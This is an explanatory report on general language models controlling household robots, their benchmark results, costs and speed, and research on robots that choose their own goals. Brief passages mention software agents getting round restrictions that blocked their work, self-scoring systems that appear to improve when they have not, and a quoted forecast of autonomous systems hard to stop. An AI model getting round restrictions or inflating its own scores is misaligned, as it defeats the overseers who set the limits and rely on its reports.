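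Even if 420 attempts had caused no accidents, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 140. At that rate, a household that asked for three chores a day, or about 1,100 a year, could expect about eight accidents a year. A company would need about 30,000 chores without an accident to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. It could complete that many only by running many robots for months, probably with a person watching at first.

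At Figure's success rate, the same household would find about 480 unfinished chores a year. At 99%, it would find 11, which most people would probably tolerate, but the robot would have to maintain that rate as its joints wore and its cameras got dirty. Nearly every household chore also uses the forearm, which was the weak point of Figure's humanoid at BMW.

Figure had taught its robots every chore in the trial in advance, whereas π0.7's tests included chores it hadn't been taught. If a family asked one of Figure's robots to clean the bath, Figure would first have to collect data on cleaning baths, though perhaps less than before, or a person would have to steer the robot.

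## General language models put in control of robots

Figure had to collect data on making beds before its robots could make a stranger's bed. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can by contrast explain how to make a bed or clean a bath, but until recently they could hardly move a robot's arm. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that could steer robot arms without extra training on robot data. If such models become fast and precise enough, a household robot might not need demonstrations of every chore.

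### From lists of steps to movements

Language models have helped to run robots since before ChatGPT. In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, in which a language model broke a request into steps. To clean up a spill, the robot would need to "obtain a rag" and "navigate to the spill", and the model had enough general knowledge not to suggest a placemat as the rag. But it couldn't carry out the steps. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, and this proved to be the harder problem. Benjie Holson, who set the robot Olympics, told Scientific American that he used to doubt the value of language models in robotics because putting the steps of making tea in order is the easy part.

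In 2023 Google took a language model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, the type that Physical Intelligence now uses. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

Later robot models became smaller so that they could react faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and computes a second of movement in 73 milliseconds, while GPT-6 Astra is thought to have trillions of parameters. Robot companies had given up much of a large model's general knowledge for speed, whereas the experiments with Astra accept slower reactions to keep that knowledge.

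### Ways to connect a model to a robot

Suppose someone wants a robot to put a plate on a stove. A language model can control the robot in several ways, which leave different amounts of the work to other software:

| Connection | What the language model produces | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | A force for each joint, many times a second | Almost nothing |
| Gripper positions | The gripper's next position, angle and opening | Works out how the joints should move |
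| Written code | A program that reads the sensors and moves the robot | Runs the program |
| Supervising a trained policy | An instruction, or a correction to a proposed movement | The policy produces the movements |

A language model can also train a new policy, by writing the reward and running the practice in simulation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared these methods in July 2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general models on robot bodies ranging from a simulated pendulum to a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. The object-handling tests used a simulated arm and LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 kitchen-style tasks. Each model made 200 attempts. After every movement, it received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then output seven numbers that set the gripper's next motion.

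The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and many of the others completed none. Understanding Robots reports an 86% success rate for MolmoAct, a specialised robot model that was familiar with these tasks.

Berman and colleagues then let the language models supervise MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Every language model did far better this way than alone, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Mythos Preview reduced performance more than some weaker Claude models did because it overrode good proposals too often.

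Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. Several newer language models completed some attempts, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Each model made only 36 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, a household robot will often face tasks that its trained policy handles badly, and those are the tasks where a supervisor can help.

Mythos Preview's direct success rate on ten of the LIBERO tasks also rose from 6% to 32% when it had a simple tool for placing a red X on the gripper camera's picture and looking up the object and distance at that point. Depth maps, which give distances for the whole picture, barely helped. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model.

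Legged robots were harder to control. Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the models responded. Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

The real four-legged robot already had a trained walking policy, so the models only had to steer, but none completed a lap of the office corridors. After detecting a target table's reflection in a glass door, Grok 4.1 Fast drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 assessed a small bin as out of the way, then steered the robot into it, and the robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

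Anthropic attributes Claude's progress with robots to general scaling and says it made no concerted effort to improve these skills. If general scaling continues to improve them, robots could benefit from the large investment in general models even when little of it goes to robotics.

### GPT-6 Astra on forty-two tasks

The next large improvement came about two months later, with GPT-6 Astra. Robocurve, a company that tests robot models independently, had measured a 5% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at putting a block in a bowl, and Astra's rate was 95%. This shows that a general model can now do simple handling reliably, but it is little evidence of how well one would do harder work, because a block is rigid and easy to grip.

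Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, giving Astra 50 attempts at each of the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. Astra chose where each gripper should go next, and ordinary planning software moved the joints. It completed 22.48% of the tasks on average, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.88% with the same controls, so most of the improvement came from the model itself.

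The average hides a very uneven performance. DM0.5 was the highest-ranked trained policy:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the request. It arranged number tiles into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy reached 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy, and never inserted tubes into a rack. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

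Without the open tasks, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* similarly argues that Astra's first place depended on how many tasks rewarded "book smarts". Astra also received written descriptions of the tasks and their scoring stages, which the trained policies did not. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Astra is the better robot controller overall, but stronger evidence that a model with no extra robot training could compete with the trained policies.

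### Better controls for the same model

Some of Astra's failures came from the software that connected it to the robot. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, started with the same controls as Zhang and colleagues and changed them step by step, testing each version on 111 attempts that covered all 42 tasks. Their scores include partial credit:

| Controls | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 |
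| Full history of images from the current attempt | 34.7 |
| Each motion stops after at most 0.8 seconds | 38.0 |
| Compact readings from the robot, including its grip | 39.8 |
| Estimated distances added to the camera images | 42.4 |
| Code to calculate positions, and no limit on decisions | 50.3 |

Stopping each motion early helped because the planning software sometimes sent the arm on a wild path across the table. In the original version, Astra received no visual feedback until the motion had finished.

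The distance information also reduced empty grasps. In a set of 42 attempts, the gripper closed on nothing 41 times without depth images and 16 times with them. The benefit remained even when a second model estimated the distances from ordinary pictures, with errors of tens of centimetres. Depth maps had done little for the models in Anthropic's study, so Astra may be better at using them, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

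With the final controls, Astra completed 43% of tasks, nearly twice its original rate. Most of the remaining failures were specific to one task, such as a plan that didn't suit the arm or an object that slipped. Wang and colleagues chose not to fix these one by one because that would come close to tuning the system to the test. The makers of a household robot would face the same long list of small problems, and theirs would not be limited to a fixed set of 42 tasks.

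*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests in which Astra also received demonstrations and far more time. Before each test, Astra studied the recordings that trained policies normally learn from and prepared notes, reference movements and small programs for itself. This raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks in SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the demonstrations, so this method would still require data on each chore.

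When the team then allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra's success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. This supports the earlier calculation about recovering from errors, but the researchers found that real robots can't retry as freely because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

Astra was also tested on eight real robot set-ups. It was good at picking up objects from a table, and sometimes moved a camera to get a better view. It had difficulty with cloth, precise contact and long tasks. In a prototype simulation of everyday needs, Astra could lose track of side effects, for example by leaving a fridge open. The simulation also kept running while Astra worked out what to do, so a command might be based on outdated information.

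Robocurve obtained a similar gain from better controls on physical arms. The task was to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, compares Astra's original controls with a version that let it adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once:

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
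| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Counting failed attempts, each success cost about $329 at first and $12.72 after the system was modified. Ten attempts are too few to show that the modified system is always reliable, but the savings in time and money are large enough to matter. Taking four minutes to stand up three bottles is still slow.

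### The price and speed of a success

Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, tested Astra on its own simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120. It built RoboLab partly because robot models are often trained in the same simulated scenes later used to test them. Nvidia warns in *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* that a high score in such tests may only mean that the model has memorised the set-up.

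unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives the main results:

| Controller | Success rate | AI cost per successful task |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 74.8% | $36.40 |
| Astra giving commands directly | 66.3% | $1.96 |
| Best specialised model on the public leaderboard | 51.0% | not given |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a specialised Nvidia model | 36.8% | not given |
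| π0.5 | 28.0% | not given |

The 51.0% comes from the leaderboard, not from Nvidia's own tests, so the conditions may have differed. Astra clearly beats even that figure, and it wasn't fine-tuned on robot data. The result is better evidence than RoboDojo that general knowledge helps with unfamiliar tasks.

Astra's higher score cost far more to achieve than its lower one. In 100 attempts, direct control would produce about 66 successes for $130, and the Codex session about 75 for $2,720, so each additional success would cost roughly $300. Direct control, at $1.96 per success, is closer to what a customer might pay, but most chores consist of many small tasks. If picking up each toy cost $1.96, tidying a living room with 14 toys would cost about $27.

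Direct control was also slow. Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per response, while the specialised models took milliseconds. On a real robot, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 replaces its planned movements every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Astra would have to become about 37 to 62 times faster to match that, or double its speed five or six times.

In some cases the difference in total time is similar. Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could remove a sheet of paper covering a bowl and put a block in the bowl. According to Understanding Robots, this took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. A person might accept a slow laundry robot that works overnight, but one that needs seven minutes to move a block would not finish a basket of clothes by morning.

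### Five dishes in ninety attempts

A test on a simulated humanoid gives the clearest evidence of what general models still can't do. On 25 November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published the first version of the test, AA-Robotics-Sim. Nine language models each controlled a virtual Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before the scored attempts, which took place in unfamiliar scenes.

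GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, scored highest, with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, and the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. The two OpenAI models were released less than three months apart, so a gain of about 25 points is fast progress, even on a benchmark this new.

None of the models put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

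GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It earned full marks for moving through a warehouse and for tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If it completed all ten attempts at each of those four tasks, it completed 21 of 60 at the other six. This matches Epoch AI's grades, which were much higher for navigation than for handling objects.

The set-up partly explains these failures. A three-fingered hand is harder to control than a plain gripper, and writing code may be a poor way to direct it. Specialised models such as Figure's Helix 02 have loaded real dishwashers. But laundry and dishes are ordinary household jobs, and a general model that cannot do them with a humanoid on sale today is not close to running a household robot by itself.

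### Replacing, directing or training specialised models

OpenAI has nevertheless reorganised its robotics work around general models. In November 2026 it dissolved its robotics team. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), the researchers joined the main research group under chief research officer Mark Chen, while the applied and hardware teams moved to the product organisation under company president Greg Brockman.

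OpenAI gave a technical reason. Early in the year, its researchers had expected robots to benefit most from video models such as Sora, which must represent how the physical world behaves to produce realistic scenes. They later found that Astra and other general models could control robots directly. OpenAI calls the change a way to speed up robotics and is still developing a humanoid. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, hopes to show the robot publicly in 2027.

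Money may also have been a reason for the reorganisation. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests". The company has changed course on robotics before. It closed an earlier team, partly because robot data was scarce, and built a new one in 2024. The reorganisation therefore shows what OpenAI now believes about general models but is weak evidence that the belief is right.

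Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movements. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) supports this view for one kind of task. In simulated tests of memory, such as counting or keeping track of hidden objects, Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts when it controlled the gripper itself. A system that used Astra only as a planner scored 79.1%, and the top trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%. The systems also differed in other ways, so direct control may not explain the whole gap.

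Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reads OpenAI's decision as a sign that the company no longer sees robotics as a special problem. He still expects robots to need small specialised models, because large ones are slow and run on distant servers. If the connection failed, a robot that depended entirely on such a server could stop halfway through lifting a pan, whereas one with a small model on board could at least put the pan down.

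Combining the two would let the large model direct the small one. Epoch AI expects general models to take over the more cognitive parts of robot tasks, such as deciding where objects belong and keeping track of a plan. Figure has used OpenAI's models in its robots for this purpose, and Elon Musk has said Grok will coordinate Tesla's humanoids. Supervision appears to have become more useful since Anthropic's study. The joint research team found that when Astra reviewed π0.5's movements before the robot made them, the two models did substantially better than either did alone. Frequent reviews were expensive, but having Astra check longer sequences of movements reduced the cost.

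General models can also train specialised ones, which avoids the problem of speed because a training program can take hours to write and improve as long as the finished policy runs quickly. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes an Nvidia experiment in which coding agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 wrote control code, tested it on real robot arms and kept what worked. The robots learned to sort small pins, cut zip ties and push graphics cards into their slots. One agent took almost five hours to master a task, and eight working in parallel took about two.

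Nvidia reports a 99% success rate when robots get up to eight attempts at each part of a task. If the attempts were independent, a 44% success rate per attempt would produce that result (1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99). The robots adjusted after each failure, so their first-attempt rate could be higher or lower. The agents still solved precise tasks, of the kind Astra did badly on in RoboDojo, without a person writing the control code. This method could reduce the cost of teaching robots many separate chores, as long as something can reset the scene and check each result.

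Companies that make specialised models have advantages of their own. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, points out that robot companies already have machines in factories and can learn from their work. Specialised models are also becoming more general. In August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist and Skild, demonstrated models that could do a task after a person showed them once. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, who like Tedrake has a commercial interest in which models succeed, says it is unclear whether any current model will dominate robotics in the long run.

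The evidence suggests that for the next few years, general models will work better directing and training specialised ones than replacing them. To replace them, general models would have to respond much faster, which could happen well before 2046. If response times halved every year, Astra's successors would match π0.7's pace by about 2032. But speed alone would not be enough. On RoboDojo, Astra failed at 96% of the precision tasks with the original controls, even though the time it took to work out each command did not disadvantage the simulated robot.

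## Machines that choose their own goals

GPT-6 Astra, Helix 2.5 and π0.7 all need a person to give them a task. In a smaller line of work, researchers are trying to build robots that find their own tasks, and some of these robots have run for hours in real rooms with little help. Researchers use the phrase "setting their own goals" for at least four different abilities, so whether these robots do so depends on which ability is meant.

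### Four kinds of goal-setting

| What the machine chooses | Example in a home | What people supply | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a given aim | Told to lay the table, the robot clears it first | The aim | Common |
| What to practise | While the family is out, the robot rehearses opening a stiff drawer | A list of tasks, or a rule for inventing them | Works in laboratories |
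| Aims within limits that people set | Told to look after the flat, the robot notices a spill and decides to wipe it up | A general purpose and the limits | Early prototypes |
| A final aim that nobody gave | The robot takes up arranging spoons in spirals, for no further purpose | No aim at all | No robot has clearly shown it |

π0.5's subtasks are steps towards a given aim. Software agents have also taken steps that nobody requested, such as getting round a restriction that blocked their work. That is usually a bad choice of means, because the agent is still pursuing the task someone gave it.

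Robots that choose among permitted aims are more recent. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that works without an instruction for each job. It keeps a memory of what the robot has seen, and one language model determines when action is needed. The system then drafts, completes and checks an ordered list of tasks. It stores the results in memory so the robot can correct its plan and avoid proposing jobs it has already done.

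In *From Language to Drives* (2026), a person states a purpose in words, and language models turn it into "drives", numerical signals that reward the robot for getting closer to fulfilling that purpose. Unlike hunger, these drives come from a person's instructions. In the real-robot test, the purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs, the robot quickly settled on the right sequence of actions.

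### Goal exploration and learning progress

The main method machines use to choose what to practise is intrinsically motivated goal exploration. "Intrinsic" means that the machine calculates its reward from its own experience, without a person setting a target. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and other researchers in Bordeaux developed the method partly to model how infants learn. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call machines that generate their own goals in this way and learn to achieve them "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "end". A program that only seeks surprising experiences doesn't qualify, because it has no representation of a goal.

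The method has four parts. Suppose a robot is learning to push a ball:

1. **A space of possible goals.** This might contain every position on the floor where the ball could end up.
2. **A rule for picking goals.** The robot favours those at which its skill is changing fastest.
3. **A policy that takes the goal as an input.** The policy π(u | x) becomes π(u | x, g), where g is the goal, so one policy can serve many goals.
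4. **A test of success.** The robot measures how close the ball came to the chosen position.

Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal, such as the target's coordinates, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. One formula can supply R for every position on the floor, so engineers don't have to write a separate reward for each.

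The robot can also reuse its failed attempts. If it tries to push the ball right and the ball rolls left, it has recorded a way to move the ball left.

To pick a goal, the program estimates the robot's competence C at each one, from 0 to 1. Learning progress is the rate at which competence changes. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, illustrate a preference that divides practice in proportion to progress. In a simplified form that compares two equal periods:

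LPᵢ = Cᵢ(recent) − Cᵢ(earlier)

share of practice for goal i = LPᵢ / (LP₁ + LP₂ + … + LPₙ)

Suppose a robot arm has three goals:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a nearby joystick (mastered) | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Steer a toy with the joystick (learnable) | 30% | 54% | 0.24 | 96% |
| Move a lamp that is out of reach (impossible) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

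The robot spends nearly all its time steering the toy. When its success levels off, its progress falls towards zero and it switches to practising other goals. By then, a new goal, such as hitting a ball with the toy, may have become learnable. Programs usually also try a few goals at random, because otherwise they would never detect that a once-impossible goal had become learnable.

Forestier and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with four joints. It faced two joysticks, one of which steered a toy-like robot that could hit a tennis ball. The ball's motion controlled a light and sounds. Nobody gave the arm a target or identified the joysticks as tools for it. It learned simple skills first, then used them to learn harder ones, such as moving the ball by steering the toy robot with the joystick. Practising several kinds of goal could teach the hard skills more efficiently than practising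 only those skills. The whole system ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer.

The researchers also added distractions, including two objects that moved at random, like a cat and a dog playing. A robot that seeks surprise might watch them forever, but one that seeks progress should stop because it never gets better at controlling them.

The robot chose its targets from sets of possible goals that engineers had supplied. It could aim to put the ball in a new place, but not to take the joystick apart. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) addressed this by having the machine learn how to represent goals. Language later made a much larger set of goals available, since a sentence can describe almost any task. But a robot can't attempt thousands of tasks to measure its progress on each. The language-model agent in *MAGELLAN* (2025)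 learns to predict its progress instead.

### AutoRT's fleet of office robots

Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* system used a language model to generate goals for 53 wheeled robots in four office buildings over seven months (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). Each robot drove to a place with some objects, where one model described the scene. The language model then suggested tasks, and a second check rejected unsuitable ones and matched the rest to a control method. The system picked one of the approved tasks at random, so it had no preference among them.

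The robots made about 77,000 attempts and covered more than 6,650 different instructions. They were far better supplied with ideas than with skills:

| Control method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted program for picking things up | 73,293 | 21% |
| Teleoperation by a person | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, Google's robot model | 936 | 4.7% |

The script accounted for 95% of the attempts and about 86% of the successes, so most of what the robots physically did was simple picking, however varied the suggestions were. Training an earlier Google robot model on the data improved it modestly. It picked objects from unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts, compared with none before, and wiped surfaces in 3 of 10, compared with 1.

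Google limited the suggestions with a "robot constitution", a list of rules in the language model's prompt. Some rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Others discouraged contact with people, animals, sharp objects and electrical equipment, or stated that the robot had only one arm. In a sample of 259 suggested tasks, 31 were unsafe or infeasible. A second check caught 17 of them, and the robots' operators refused the other 14.

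Ahn and colleagues also put toy animals, sharp objects and people in front of the robots. Only 18% of the suggestions were both safe and feasible without the constitution, compared with 83% when it was used at both stages. The rules clearly helped, but the robots still needed human supervision, with one person watching three to five mobile robots at a time.

### Robots that choose what to practise

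More recent systems have run longer between human interventions. In *Tether* (2026), a real robot practised six tasks for about 26 hours and succeeded in 1,085 of 1,946 attempts. People intervened five times, about once every five hours. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate instructions from the robot's camera images. The robot can play unattended for up to eight hours, while a safety filter keeps its arm inside a restricted area.

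Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, tested whether choosing what to practise makes a robot better. Their system, FIND, controlled a real arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. The researchers listed eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as hanging up the mug and taking it down. After each attempt, a vision-language model looked at the table and identified which tasks were now possible. Because each task ended where its reverse began, nobody had to reset the table.

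Of the possible tasks, FIND favours those the robot often fails. Each task gets a weight of 1 − p, where p is its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum so that the robot keeps checking easy tasks. In a separate query, the vision-language model compares pictures from before and after an attempt to judge whether it succeeded, and that judgment is the reward for training.

The robot started with a version of π0.5 that had learned from 50 demonstrations of each task. Practice raised its average success rate, as judged by people, from 55% to 71.9%. Improvement was much slower when the robot did not favour the tasks it did poorly. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed a person to rearrange the objects 30 times, or once every 12 minutes. At that rate, a household robot practising for eight hours overnight would need a person's help 40 times.

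Failure rate is a simpler guide than learning progress, but it works only because people chose achievable tasks. With the three goals in the earlier example, FIND's rule would devote about two-thirds of practice to the lamp the robot cannot reach.

RATs, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, invents its own tasks. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, prompt a language model to be exploratory and show it the scene, the robot's existing skills and its past failures. The model suggests several tasks, and the system practises the one with the highest score. For a task with one object and one skill, the score is:

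score = 1/√(n + 1) × 4r(1 − r)

Here n is the number of times the robot has tried that combination, and r is a cautious estimate of its success rate with the skill. The second part of the formula peaks at r = 0.5, when the task is neither trivial nor hopeless. An untried combination with r = 0.9 scores 0.36, while one tried eight times with r = 0.5 scores 0.33, so the robot would choose the first, which is easier but newer.

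When RATs succeeds at a task, it saves useful parts of the program as skills for later. After playing in simulation, it completed 43.8% of the tasks in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, compared with 23.2% for an earlier coding agent. On a second benchmark, MolmoSpaces, it scored 38%, compared with 21%. RATs also plans and checks its work more elaborately than the earlier agent, so play may not explain the whole gain. In a cleaner test, the earlier agent used the skills RATs had saved, and its success rate rose by a smaller but still useful 8.9 percentage points in a different simulator and 8.8 points on real robots.

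A system that sets and scores its own tasks can appear to improve when it hasn't. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) warns that the tasks may get easier while the ability that matters stays the same. The risk applies to *SIMA 2* (2025), in which Google's Gemini model both sets tasks for an agent in virtual worlds and scores the attempts. FIND's result is more convincing because people judged the final success rate separately.

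Bad ideas are expensive when a robot carries them out in a real home. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) identifies the cost of carrying out open-ended proposals as the main difference between physical robots and software agents. One way to reduce that cost is to practise in simulation first. A system called RoboGen generates both a task and a simulated place to learn it, and one policy trained on such tasks worked on a real robot without further training.

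### Thirteen agents on an island

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a machine more freedom than any of these robots had. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a coding assistant, Claude Code, in control of a body on a simulated island. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score. The researchers called the assistant Eko. It received the message "Begin", and a program told it to continue whenever it stopped. Thirteen copies ran separately for 30 hours each. The island reset every hour, but Eko kept its notes.

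The agents climbed hills, built towers, spelled out names and invented versions of basketball and bowling, though some did nothing for a while. One made a different picture out of cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another checked its juggling record, found that the "catches" had been too quick to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

The agents learned useful things from this activity. In a later test, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. Six had discovered that a block goes much higher if Eko throws it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes about this trick, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point, up from 60 seconds. But a mistaken note could hold an agent back.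 One had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed the error.

These are the strongest examples so far of a machine taking up aims that nobody listed or rewarded, but people still influenced those aims. The main runs included a file that described Eko as curious and easily bored, although the researchers also ran five agents without it. Even those five used a language model trained on human writing, which is full of games and building projects. The aims were also short-lived, and no agent had to choose between its own project and a person's request.

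Agents may choose more of their own activities as general models improve, even if nobody designs them to. A language model rated the play of agents that used three versions of Claude, and the most capable version scored about five times as high as the least capable. But the comparison covers only one company's models and depends on the rating model's judgement of what counts as play.

Eko didn't face a real robot's physical difficulties, because it received the exact position of every object as text and handled objects through commands such as "Pickup". Cloos and colleagues don't recommend giving working robots the same freedom, and they say robots shouldn't improvise in a factory.

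### Whether a designed curiosity rule counts

In all these systems, people decided at least part of what the machine could want or do:

| System | Space of goals | Reward or rule for choosing | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with joysticks, 2017 | Engineers defined it | Engineers chose learning progress | A fixed arm and five-second movements |
| AutoRT, 2024 | A language model proposed tasks under Google's rules | Random choice among approved tasks | Google's rules, driving boundaries and human supervisors |
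| RATs, 2026 | A language model proposed tasks after a prompt from researchers | Researchers wrote the scoring formula | The basic skills and scenes that researchers supplied |
| FIND, 2026 | Researchers listed eight tasks | Researchers chose the failure-rate rule, and a model judged success | One tabletop |
| Eko, 2026 | The agent invented its activities | No reward during the run | The island and six commands |

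Sceptics conclude that curiosity only replaces one human-set goal, such as pushing a ball, with a more general one, learning as fast as possible. Johannes Jaeger, a researcher at the University of Vienna, argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that an algorithm's goals are "always imposed from outside", even when it selects its own tasks, and that language models will never set their own goals.

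The usual reply is that people didn't choose their basic drives either. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that organisms get no reward function from nature, so evolution must have produced their intrinsic preferences. If a person's goals count as their own even though hunger and curiosity came from natural selection, then a robot's goals can't fail to count as its own just because they came from outside it.

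Research on fruit flies gives this reply some support. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained artificial agents with 20 intrinsic-motivation algorithms and no external reward. One algorithm closely reproduced the differences in how individual flies explore. The researchers suggest that this variety helps the fly population cover as many different situations as possible. So a simple mathematical objective may describe the spontaneous behaviour of both animals and robots, though the match doesn't prove that the fly's brain works like the algorithm.

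Jaeger also argues that a living thing continually makes its own parts, and that its most basic goal is to keep doing so. A bacterium that stops pursuing food dies, whereas a robot that ignores its battery stops only until someone plugs it in. The comparison with evolution doesn't address this difference. The central question is whether a goal has to grow out of self-maintenance to be the machine's own. Jaeger's opponents can reasonably deny that it does, since a person may care about chess or a distant galaxy without any benefit to survival.

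Part of Jaeger's wider case now looks weaker. In 2023 he wrote that algorithms can't deal with common sense or ambiguous situations, among other things. General models have since become good at interpreting vague requests, and GPT-6 Astra beat specialised robot models most clearly at this. That progress doesn't refute his claim about goals, but it is a reason to doubt arguments that no future software could have a particular ability.

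Watching a machine may not be enough to tell whether it has goals of its own. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares two kinds of simulated creature that evolved in the same environment and did equally well. Signals in one kind of brain flowed only forwards, while parts of the other influenced one another. Albantakis argues that only the second was an autonomous whole, so one has to know a system's internal structure, as well as what it does, to say whether its goals mean anything to it. By this standard, two household robots could behave identically even if only one had goals of its own.

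Van Lier and colleagues draw a more practical distinction between rules that fix the content of a machine's behaviour, such as which task to do, and rules that fix only its form. A rule of the second kind, such as "learn as much as possible", leaves the particular goals open, so a robot that follows it makes real decisions that its designers may not foresee.

The forecast depends more on the choice of standard than on the date. Robots were setting their own goals by 2017 if picking targets under a designed rule is enough. No robot that runs on ordinary software will qualify by 2046 if a goal must come from a living, self-maintaining body. The forecast is uncertain only under a standard between these two. One such standard would require a robot to keep up a project for weeks that served no instruction, training reward or assigned purpose. Eko's projects came fairly close to this in a simulation,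 but they lasted hours and required no one to give anything up.

### Estimates of when machines will set their own goals

Very few named experts have estimated when machines might set their own goals, apart from answering survey questions about the traits of AI systems in 2043. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has given the clearest individual estimate. According to Dataconomy, he saw no self-improving or autonomous systems at the time, but thought AI systems might begin to set goals, improve their own code and act autonomously within five to ten years. Windows Central quotes him as saying that it might take "military-grade intervention" to stop a system that could do all this and also gather its own resources.

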